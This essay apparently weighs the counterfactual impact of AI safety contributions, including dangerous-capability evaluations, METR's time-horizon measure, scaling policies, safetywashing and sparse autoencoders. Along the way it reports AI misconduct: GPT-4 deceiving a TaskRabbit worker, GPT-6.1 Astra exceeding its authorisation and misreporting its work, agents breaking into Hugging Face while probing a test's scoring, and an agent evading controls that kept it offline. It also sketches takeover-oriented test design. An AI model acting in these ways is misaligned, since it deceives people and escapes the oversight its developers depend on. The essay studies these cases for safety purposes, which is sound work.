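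The stars don't seem to have kept outsiders away deliberately. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Outsiders may have been reluctant to challenge somebody so eminent, since they mostly entered fields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist. Fewer also seem to have entered when the star's collaborators controlled funding or journals, or when the field was closely knit. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because fields with more eminent stars may differ in other ways.

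A leading scientist can hold a field to one set of ideas for years, and the field can become more open afterwards. This is some evidence for path dependence, though of a temporary kind. AI safety is a young field in which a few people have had a lot of influence, and they could discourage newcomers without meaning to. But Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, and AI safety research is organised differently, since much of it happens inside companies.

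### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to calculate what a lasting change is worth. They consider some feature of the world, such as companies testing for disclosure, and an event that affects it. T is how long the feature lasts given the event, and V is the total value it contributes. ΔT and ΔV are the differences the event makes to T and V. They then define

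- significance = ΔV/ΔT, the average value of the time that the event adds,
- persistence = T,
- contingency = ΔT/T, the share of the feature's duration that depends on the event.

Multiplying the three gives ΔV, because everything else cancels out.

Suppose companies test for disclosure for 120 months, and each month is worth 1. If nobody else would ever have built such a test, ΔT is 120 months, contingency is 1, and Toronto's work is worth 1 × 120 × 1 = 120. If Zurich would have published the same test eight months later, and companies would have stopped using it on the same date, ΔT is 8 months. Contingency is 8/120, or about 7%, and the value is 1 × 120 × 8/120 = 8.

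Now suppose the practice lasts for 100 years. With no rival, Toronto's work is worth 1,200. With Zurich eight months behind, it is still worth only 8, because contingency falls by the same factor as persistence rises. Low contingency therefore reduces an apparently lasting redirection to a speed-up, however long the practice lasts. If a test has shaped company policy for ten years, it has been persistent, but we can infer little about Toronto's impact from that until we know its contingency.

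In practice, contingency is uncertain. Suppose again that there was a 70% chance that Zurich would have published the same test eight months later, and a 30% chance that nobody would ever have published one. Over ten years, the expected value of Toronto's work is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 120 = 41.6 months, and 36 of those months come from the 30% chance. If a change would last a long time, even a fairly small chance that nobody else would have made it can matter more than a likely speed-up.

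Under this framework, how contingent a contribution is still depends on how we describe it. If Zurich would have published its different test eight months later, disclosure testing is fully contingent on Toronto, but honesty testing in general is only 7% contingent. To avoid overcounting, we must also subtract the value of the test that Toronto displaced. If Zurich's test of honesty under questioning is worth 0.6 a month, companies would have gained 112 × 0.6 = 67.2 from it, so Toronto's work is worth 120 − 67.2 = 52.8.

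MacAskill and colleagues say their definitions work best when an event mainly changes how long something lasts. If Toronto made a test better without changing how long companies used it, ΔT would be zero and we couldn't calculate its significance. For such cases, they suggest defining significance as V/T and contingency as ΔV/V instead. With the same numbers, the contingency of honesty testing is then 52.8/120, or 44%, which is a more useful answer than 7%.

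### How a speed-up becomes a redirection

Speeding up work on a safeguard can have a lasting effect if the safeguard then arrives before the danger instead of after it. Suppose AI agents become able to sabotage their developers' software in month 30, and a method for detecting sabotage would otherwise arrive in month 34. Bringing the method forward by eight months would give it to companies in month 26, before they need it, while bringing it forward by only three months would still leave them exposed for a month.

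This is a redirection only if something lasting would have happened while companies were exposed. For example, an agent might have left a hidden flaw that remained in later software. If nothing lasting would have happened, companies are in the same position by month 35 either way, and the method's early arrival was only a speed-up.

A speed-up can also get a contribution out in time for a decision window, a period in which people make a choice that they won't soon reopen. Suppose a standards body will choose a test in March and review its choice five years later. If Toronto publishes in January, the body can choose it. If it publishes in September, it has to wait nearly five years, and by then companies will have staff and records that favour the test chosen in March. Publishing a year before January wouldn't help much more, so the value of an earlier date rises suddenly at the window instead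 of growing month by month.

In Pólya's urn, the later a red ball is added, the less it changes the final share of red balls. Adding the same ball earlier therefore changes the final share as well as the timing. Where early choices are reinforced in this way, even a few months can change the result, so it would be wrong to dismiss a contribution just because somebody else was about to make it.

Being early isn't always good, though. If Toronto hurries to meet the March deadline with a poor test, it may keep out a better one that would have been ready by the next review. Toronto might do more good by persuading the standards body to wait, or to review its choice after one year instead of five.

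### Differential progress

If the order of arrival matters, people who want to reduce risk should try to advance safeguards relative to dangers. Nick Bostrom calls this differential technological development, and *differential progress* is a broader term. One argument for it is that people can sometimes change which of two technologies arrives first even if they can't prevent either.

Speeding up all research equally doesn't do this. If everything went 10% faster, the sabotage in the example would become possible after about 27 months and the detection method would arrive after about 31, so companies would still be exposed for more than three and a half months.

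The main objection is that safety and capability work are hard to separate. A method for making models follow instructions also makes them more useful, as the dispute over RLHF showed. Suppose the project that brings the detection method forward by eight months, from month 34 to month 26, also brings the danger forward by d months from month 30. The method then comes first only if d is less than four. At d = 3, the method still arrives before the danger. At d = 5, companies are exposed for one month instead of four, but everyone working on other safeguards has five fewer months.

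The objection therefore doesn't rule out work with some effect on capabilities, but it does mean that someone has to estimate the size of that effect, which is difficult. When Christiano and Habryka tried to do this for the release of ChatGPT, Habryka's guesses were several times as large as Christiano's.

People who defend mixed projects may reply that AI companies would soon have made the capability improvement anyway, while nobody else was working on the safety side. This is sometimes true, but it is also a convenient thing for them to believe, so they should look just as carefully for others working on the safety side. If a company wanted the method because it made its products more useful, it had a reason to develop both the capability and the safety parts.

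### A world without the early safety movement

The largest dispute of this kind is about the AI safety movement itself. Some people blame Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about advanced AI, and the effective altruism movement for helping to start the race they feared. Their warnings drew attention to how powerful AI might become, and several leading companies were founded with safety as part of their purpose. On this view, the movement's main effect was a harmful speed-up.

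The risk researcher David Manheim answers by imagining a history in which Yudkowsky never spoke to Bostrom or to the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and those companies don't exist. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese laboratories develop language models slowly and sell them as ordinary business software. Nobody talks about general intelligence, and developers do little training on human preferences because it is expensive. When a model causes an accident, companies add monitoring screens.

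Eventually somebody notices that larger models work much better. By then computer chips are more advanced and plentiful, so progress is very fast. By the start of 2027, companies have built extremely capable models for internal use, but there is almost no research on how to control them. The world has lost most of its extra time and is less prepared.

Manheim says the story isn't evidence, but it does show that "without the movement, AI would have come later" doesn't imply "without the movement, we would be safer". The story's conclusion depends heavily on the supply of chips. In the story, the Dutch company ASML licenses its chip-making technology to several manufacturers during the pandemic, and they expand production before most people notice the demand from AI. If fewer people had been buying chips for AI, manufacturers might have expanded more slowly. Powerful AI would then have arrived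 years later, and people might have had time to start worrying about it for other reasons.

Others doubt that the movement could have changed AI's general direction. In an online discussion, one participant estimated that culture and path dependence were about 50% responsible for the race to build AI that acts independently, because particular beliefs about AGI had influenced the leading companies. Another thought that research is less path-dependent than people think. In their view, companies would have moved towards AI that replaces human workers whoever had started the field, because adding computing power has worked so well and such AI would be much more valuable than AI that assists workers.

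If that is right, Pólya's urn is a poor model of how AI itself developed, because one colour had a large advantage from the start. It could still be a good model of how companies and governments deal with AI. Profit gives companies a strong reason to build larger models, but it doesn't determine which dangers they test for or whether they let outsiders check. Those choices could depend much more on who was involved early.

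The movement may also have redirected concern about AI that could have arisen without it. Another participant in these discussions thought that people would have taken up AI safety anyway, but that Yudkowsky and others had given it unusually careful habits of thought. Someone replied that groups commonly think of themselves as especially virtuous, so members' opinions on this should carry less weight. Another worried that the early writers had filled AI models' training data with stories of conflict between humans and machines, which would be a redirection for the worse.

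## Evaluations: tests, measures and company commitments

If early choices can settle which dangers companies test for, the history of testing is a good place to look for redirections. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Three contributions have clear dates and known rivals: the first pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities, a measure of progress called the time horizon, and company policies that tie precautions to test results.

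### Testing GPT-4 before its release

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave access to ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center that is now a separate organisation called METR. The team wanted to know whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously by copying itself to a new server and earning the money to keep running there.

The team's leader, Beth Barnes, described the method in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview. The testers imagined the easiest way for an AI to take over, picked out the hardest steps and turned them into tasks, such as using a credit card to set up a server running a copy of itself. When the model failed, they considered whether slightly different tools would have helped, supplied them and tried again. GPT-4 couldn't browse the web, so a person carried out its browsing commands. The testers also couldn't fine-tune the model, so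 they sometimes chose the best of several outputs or corrected its mistakes by hand, to estimate what it might do after more training.

In one test, GPT-4 used a worker from the website TaskRabbit to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment. But overall, GPT-4 was ineffective at autonomous replication, according to the safety report OpenAI published with the model.

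#### Who else was close

OpenAI didn't need ARC Evals for the general idea of testing models for dangerous capabilities. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI and its other testers also checked GPT-4's ability to carry out cyberattacks and buy certain chemicals. Google DeepMind was working on tests of manipulation, including a game in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

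These groups were much less independent than two laboratories racing to describe a protein, so it would be a mistake to count each organisation as a separate discoverer. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* has 21 authors, including staff from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Paul Christiano, who had co-founded the Alignment Research Center after leaving OpenAI. They thank the participants of a February 2023 workshop on dangerous capabilities, which Jade Leung of OpenAI helped organise. Barnes had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI.

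The British programme followed work that others had begun. The government announced an AI taskforce with £100 million in April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, as Computer Weekly reported. In June, the responsible department had only one researcher specialising in the most advanced AI. By September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had named ARC Evals as a partner and Christiano as an adviser, and said it was building on other organisations' work. Leung joined in October and later became its chief technology officer, according to the *Fourth progress report* of the AI Safety Institute (AISI). By February 2024, the taskforce had become AISI and had begun testing models before release.

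That was about 11 months after GPT-4's release, but the gap is a poor estimate of ARC Evals' lead because ARC Evals helped the institute. Without ARC Evals, OpenAI would still have tested GPT-4 for some dangerous capabilities, so the lead in testing of any kind was probably close to zero.

ARC Evals may have brought testing by outsiders forward by several months or a year, though this is only a guess. Without it, Barnes and Christiano might well have done similar work inside a company, which would then have been judging its own model. The taskforce described such self-testing as companies "marking their own homework". METR likewise argued on an early version of its website that a company shouldn't decide alone whether to release a model that could cause a global catastrophe.

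#### The choice of what to test

Deciding to test for autonomous replication looks more like a redirection. OpenAI's other tests concerned how people could misuse GPT-4, while ARC Evals tested whether it could operate without people. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) developed the idea further in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* and argued that forecasts of this ability should inform security and monitoring.

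Anthropic made it one of the thresholds for stricter safeguards in its first safety policy, in September 2023. Just under 13 months later, the company demoted the threshold to a "checkpoint" that would only prompt further testing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its list of past changes that the company no longer thought these abilities required the stricter safeguards at the levels it had first considered. The company also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research. So the redirection was real, but its original form didn't last long at Anthropic.

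Testing can also speed up the wrong things. Shevlane and colleagues warn that publishing a result may show competitors what is possible, and that a company that learns it is behind may cut corners to catch up. Other developers could train models on a set of dangerous test questions.

### Measuring AI progress in human time

A threshold is either crossed or not, so it gives little idea of how fast models are approaching it. METR introduced a continuous measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

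METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve for how the model's chance of success, p, falls as the human time, t, rises. The curve can be written as

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)ᵏ.

The left side is the odds of success. The *time horizon*, h, is the task length at which the odds are even, and k describes how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer.

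Suppose h is 60 minutes and k is 1. The model's odds of completing a 15-minute task are then 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, and its chance of completing a four-hour task is 20%. Its 50% time horizon is an hour, and its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. These times are how long the tasks would take a person, and the model may take much more or less time.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave 50% time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

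Others soon used the measure. AISI estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, and Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the horizon was doubling roughly every four months. Developers still publish ordinary benchmark scores with each new model, but the time horizon seems to have replaced them for forecasting. They were never well suited to it, because a model can't score above 100% and it is hard to say what a rise from 70% to 80% means for anybody's job.

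#### Would another index have done?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. METR's doubling time had also become shorter, so even without METR, people would have learned about the acceleration from Epoch's index.

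But Epoch's index has no natural unit. A government minister would learn very little from hearing that GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167, but can understand that AI systems used to manage tasks that take people minutes and now manage tasks that take them hours. If people had relied on Epoch's index instead, they would probably have reached similar conclusions about the pace of progress but found it harder to predict what would happen next.

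In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the researcher Richard Ngo had already proposed describing AI systems by how long a human expert would need to match them. Nobody turned this into a widely used measure for about two years. That suggests METR had few close rivals, but there may also have been little to measure while models could do only very short tasks. Once models improved, somebody else might have started timing people on tasks within a year or so.

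It is uncertain how long the measure will remain usable. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and said that it couldn't reliably measure anything longer with its current tasks. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. For a 40-hour horizon, it needs many tasks that each take a skilled person a working week. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows from 16 hours to 128 in a year, and the cost of timing people on the tasks grows with it.

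Forecasters may then go back to general indices or find another measure. Either way, METR has got people used to asking how long a task AI can handle, and they could keep asking even when nobody can measure it well any more.

### Policies that tie precautions to tests

A test protects people only if someone acts on the result. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised specific precautions if its models reached certain capabilities. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. For example, a model that could help people make biological weapons would require stricter protections against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the most demanding part, a promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures couldn't keep up.

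Much of this was already under discussion. Four months earlier, Shevlane and colleagues had recommended that developers write internal policies for evaluations and delay or pause training if the results were worrying enough. In June, Barnes said her team was drafting standards under which companies would build models more capable than GPT-4 only after careful tests or with another argument that they were safe. Anthropic's contribution was to commit itself, at least on paper, before its main competitors did.

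OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Announcing the third version of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) says the policy encouraged both companies to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". That description fits OpenAI, which took three months, better than DeepMind, which took eight.

The order of events also doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the later frameworks. Staff from both companies had helped write the May 2023 recommendations, and the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit that November. The two companies would probably have produced something similar within about a year anyway.

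This may still have been more than a speed-up, because governments were about to decide what to ask of companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. If no company had already adopted such a policy, governments might have asked for less. After Seoul, AISI organised a conference to help companies design their frameworks more quickly.

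California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act now call on developers of the most advanced models to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic says the principles behind the earlier voluntary policies helped shape these rules. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes the company but credits it with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to write frameworks, an idea SB 53 and RAISE then put into law. A legal duty to publish a framework is probably harder for a company to drop than its own promise.

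### What version 3.0 dropped

Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, 29 months after the original. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't.

Two conditions for delay remain, both for models that could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match their precautions. Neither condition applies if some competitors are close and careless, which is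 when Anthropic would have lost the most by keeping its old promise to pause.

Anthropic's main reason is that a company which pauses alone lets the least careful developers set the pace. The company had hoped that governments would act once models reached dangerous levels, but governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. A report by the research organisation RAND describes the security needed to keep out the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

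Another reason is that the test results were inconclusive. Anthropic had expected it to be clear when a model crossed one of its thresholds. By 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company took precautions anyway, but it had only weak evidence to persuade others.

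Anthropic had already loosened the old promise. In October 2024, it allowed six months instead of three between full rounds of testing and stopped relying on tests specified in advance. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. That May, the month it first activated its third safety level, it excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that level's security had to withstand. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. But the company could rewrite the policy whenever it became inconvenient, and it did so repeatedly. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

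The promise to pause may never have been tested. Anthropic says the situation it feared, in which a careful company stops while others carry on without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen. The promise could still have affected what the company did. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content, which it introduced in May 2025. Some competitors have introduced similar filters, so the policy's effect may have been a speed-up, perhaps with some influence on the design.

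The practice of writing down risks and publishing an account of them has lasted, and Version 3.0 extends it by requiring a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. The promise to stop lasted less than two and a half years, because it depended on a company continuing to accept a disadvantage that its competitors didn't share.

### Whether tests have stopped a release

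Around 2024, some people in AI safety argued that evaluations might do more harm than good. They said that no evaluation had blocked or delayed a release, and that no outside evaluation had forced a company to do anything. They also argued that tests took up researchers' time and made companies look responsible. Other critics doubted that anyone had a workable plan in case a model turned out to be dangerous. At least one of the critics has since started running evaluations for the EU's AI Act, because the law attaches consequences to the results.

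OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The model was meant to do complicated work in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex with less human help. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it was less likely than its predecessor to give up on hard tasks but did worse in two safety evaluations. It sometimes went beyond its task without asking, tried to use outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

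Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting on its work. Jain also described a trade-off (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and making sure it didn't do unsafe or unauthorised things.

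So tests have now stopped at least one release. It is harder to say how much of that decision to credit to the tests, because at least three other things could have contributed.

The first is that summer's incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and another of its models accessed an Australian health database. On 20 September, an agent in training got around the controls meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI said that the agent wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra, so the episode wasn't direct evidence against that model. But releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its authority would have looked much worse after those incidents than a year earlier.

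Commercial interest may have mattered too. Customers don't want an assistant that does things they haven't approved and then misreports them. OpenAI already had other new products to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But it still gave something up by shelving the model, which Gangwar writes was expected to be a major improvement, and the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

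There is less evidence that outside evaluators caused the decision. Jain's reasons concern OpenAI's own tests. AISI found that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was more likely than older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. In one test with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, it completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*). But AISI published this on 28 September, the day the shelving became public, and OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on 3 September. AISI's work may have made OpenAI more cautious about the next model, but there is no public evidence that it did.

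If the incidents had happened but OpenAI hadn't run its tests, it would have had little reason to think that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than the model it was already selling. If it had run the tests but the incidents hadn't happened, it might have released the model and described the problems in a safety report. If so, the tests and the incidents were both necessary, and we can credit each with the whole effect, as with the two founders who couldn't have started their organisation alone. This account fits well with the equilibrium argument that companies do more safety work after visible failures.

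The incidents were also linked to evaluations, since the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. METR concluded in its August 2026 investigation that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a badly managed test could cause the harm it was meant to detect. Evaluations may therefore have contributed to OpenAI's caution in September partly because one went wrong in July.

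The shelving also gives little support to the kind of test that ARC Evals introduced. In 2023, Barnes's team mostly tested what models were capable of, because she didn't think alignment was good enough to be much of a safeguard. GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in how it tended to behave. It didn't report its own work accurately, and Toronto's imaginary test measures something close to that. Shevlane and colleagues had called for both kinds of test and expected alignment tests to be harder to build.

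### Scores that rise anyway

OpenAI's tests were informative partly because a more persistent model could do worse on them. On many safety tests, more capable models nearly always do better, so a rising score may reflect progress that would have come anyway.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how common this is. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on ordinary benchmarks, such as mathematics and general knowledge. To give each model a single capability score, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the models' results vary most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability, after adjusting the safety scores so that higher always meant safer.

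| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting harmful answers | −31% |
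| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the average correlation between two ordinary capability benchmarks was 67.5%. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability. They call it *safetywashing* when somebody presents an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety. It needn't be deliberate, since people tend to assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research.

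How a test is scored can decide which group it belongs to. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A score that measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 20.1%.

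Suppose a model's score on a safety test rises from 60 to 75 after a new method is applied, but the model has also become more capable, and other models that capable usually score 72. The method's counterfactual impact is then about 3 of the 15 points. Scaling would have produced the other 12 regardless of who worked on the problem.

This reasoning can go too far, because a high correlation may be the result of earlier safety work. If every developer adopts a method that works better on larger models, the safety score will then rise with capability, even though it might not have otherwise. Ren and colleagues recommend judging new techniques partly by whether they have this effect. Developers who can afford larger models may also spend more on safety training. That can't fully explain the correlation for TruthfulQA, which was still 69.7% among base models, before the later training that turns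 them into chatbots.

The figures also describe models from 2024. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), several of the same researchers tried to separate honesty from accuracy by checking whether models under pressure contradicted what they otherwise appeared to believe. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. This supports the earlier distinction, although it isn't an independent check. GPT-6.1 Astra, from another developer, also got better at finishing hard tasks and worse at reporting honestly on them, but it is a single case.

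The negative correlations in the table may be the most useful for somebody choosing what to work on. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to concentrate on problems that will remain or get worse as models grow. Sycophancy, for example, tends to get worse with scale, so a method that merely keeps it steady has had an effect that scaling wouldn't have produced. Somebody else might still have invented the same method, however.

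## Interpretability: a method found several times

Interpretability is the study of how AI models arrive at their outputs. Researchers in its mechanistic branch study the numbers a model computes along the way to try to work out what they represent and how the model uses them. In 2023, two groups published the same method, the sparse autoencoder, within about a month of each other. Both recorded in detail whose work they used and whom they talked to, so we can estimate lead times with less guesswork than in most of AI safety.

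### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers called activations. Each number, or neuron, usually stands for more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

One explanation is *superposition*. A model may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, called a direction. This can work because only a few concepts matter at any moment.

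A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few active features. Call the list of activations x. The autoencoder converts x into a list of feature strengths, f, which is usually much longer than x but mostly zeros. It then adds up one direction per feature, in proportion to the strengths, to get a rebuilt list, x̂. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

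‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The first term is the sum of the squared differences between the real and rebuilt activations, so it penalises inaccuracy. The second is λ times the sum of the feature strengths, which penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once. If λ is too small, too many features are active for anybody to interpret them, and if it is too large, the rebuilt activations are inaccurate.

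Suppose the autoencoder has only one feature, its true strength is 2, and λ is 1. If the autoencoder gives it a strength of s, the loss is (2 − s)² + s, which is lowest at s = 1.5. For a feature with a true strength of 0.4, the loss is lowest at s = 0. So the penalty switches weak features off, as intended, but it also makes the autoencoder underestimate strong ones.

### From word vectors to language models

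The idea is older than modern language models. In the 1990s, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field modeled vision in the brain using sparse coding, which represents data with a few active elements from a large set. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues later applied it to word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. They found that the embedding of an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of embeddings for its separate meanings, and that sparse coding can recover those meanings. Bricken and colleagues note that another group had also studied word embeddings, using a sparse autoencoder.

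The general name for finding such a set of directions is dictionary learning. In March 2021, Zeyu Yun, Olshausen and two others applied it to a 12-layer transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. They looked for fewer features than the model had dimensions, so they weren't trying to undo superposition.

*Toy Models of Superposition*, which Anthropic published in September 2022, gave people a reason to try that. It suggested training models without superposition, using dictionary learning on ordinary models, or combining the two.

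About three months later, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, reported testing a very simple autoencoder on artificial activations. They generated the activations from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions, and the autoencoder recovered nearly all of the features. The results on a real six-layer language model were unclear. The three, who worked at the AI company Conjecture, published early so that others could build on their work.

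Sharkey, Braun and Millidge did most of their remaining work in January and February 2023, according to their slides, *Minor sparse coding update*. In June, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* confirmed the results on artificial data and mentioned that Trenton Bricken had done the same at Anthropic. Two fuller papers followed. The first was *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), a project that Sharkey supervised.

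| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2023 | 4 October 2023 |
| Language model | Mainly Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | A one-layer transformer |
| Where they looked | Mainly the residual stream, which carries information between layers | A layer of 512 neurons |
| Examples for training the autoencoder | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Encoder and decoder | Same weights | Separate weights |

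Both papers use the loss given above, and both groups found features that were easier to interpret than neurons. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each feature, then checked how well another model could predict the feature's activity from the description. Their features did much better than the alternatives in early layers but barely better in the last one. Replacing one layer's activations with a version rebuilt from the features also lost information, raising the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

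Bricken and colleagues used at least 160 times as many training examples and found that more data made the features clearer. They also examined individual features in much more detail, and their result became the best known.

### How much sooner it arrived

The groups were in close contact. Sharkey and colleagues thanked Bricken for comments in 2022. Cunningham and four colleagues thanked Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to the Anthropic paper, and that paper's acknowledgments include four of the five. All three projects responded to *Toy Models of Superposition*. The race model assumes that groups work separately, so it would overcount the independent attempts.

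Cunningham and colleagues had already shown that sparse autoencoders find interpretable features in language models, so people would have known this even if Anthropic had never published *Towards Monosemanticity*. If that finding is taken as the paper's contribution, Anthropic's lead time was zero.

The speed-up was probably longer for a demonstration thorough enough to persuade large companies to invest. One critic of interpretability later recalled that friends had tried the general idea earlier and that it hadn't seemed to work. Sharkey suspected that his group's first autoencoders for a language model had needed more training. So the extra scale and care may have mattered a lot.

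Google DeepMind published its first progress report on sparse autoencoders in April 2024, six months after Anthropic's paper, and OpenAI published a much larger study in June, eight months after it. These are follower lags, since both companies could learn from Anthropic's example. But several of the OpenAI researchers had already discussed the work with Cunningham and colleagues or commented on it, so they would probably have pursued it without Anthropic's paper. A reasonable range for Anthropic's lead is zero to nine months, and the upper end depends mostly on a judgement of how persuasive the smaller paper by Cunningham and colleagues would have been.

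Sharkey estimated that the interim report had probably advanced this line of research by "somewhere between 0.1 to 4 counterfactual months of progress", which he considered a win. The Anthropic paper broadly supports his estimate. It credits Sharkey and colleagues with concentrating on sparse autoencoders when Anthropic was exploring them as one of several approaches. Because Anthropic was already exploring them, the report can't have saved it much time.

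The answer changes again if we remove everything the AI safety community did. Conjecture and Anthropic both had safety as a central aim, and Cunningham and colleagues thank safety funders and a safety training programme for their support. Each group could have replaced the others' work, but that doesn't tell us what people outside the community would have done. The nearest outside work was Yun's, and no well-known successor appeared in the 21 months between it and the interim report.

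| Contribution removed | What would have remained | Rough lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 paper | The paper by Cunningham and colleagues | 0 to 9 months |
| The 2022 interim report | Anthropic's own experiments | 0.1 to 4 months (Sharkey's estimate) |
| All the safety community's work on the method | Yun's work and older sparse coding | Probably over a year, but very uncertain |

### Who chose features and circuits

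A few months' lead would matter less than a choice that determined what a whole field studied. There is some reason to think a few people made such a choice. In 2020, Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", and several colleagues proposed that neural networks consist of meaningful features connected into circuits, which are small groups of features that carry out a computation together. Olah later co-founded Anthropic and helped write *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity*. So the same small group supplied the field's vocabulary, its main hypothesis and its best-known demonstration.

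Path dependence could then have kept people working on sparse autoencoders. When Anthropic's paper came out, Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who had seen early results, released two trained autoencoders, a tutorial and his training code. These made it much easier to start a project on sparse autoencoders than on a method nobody had built tools for.

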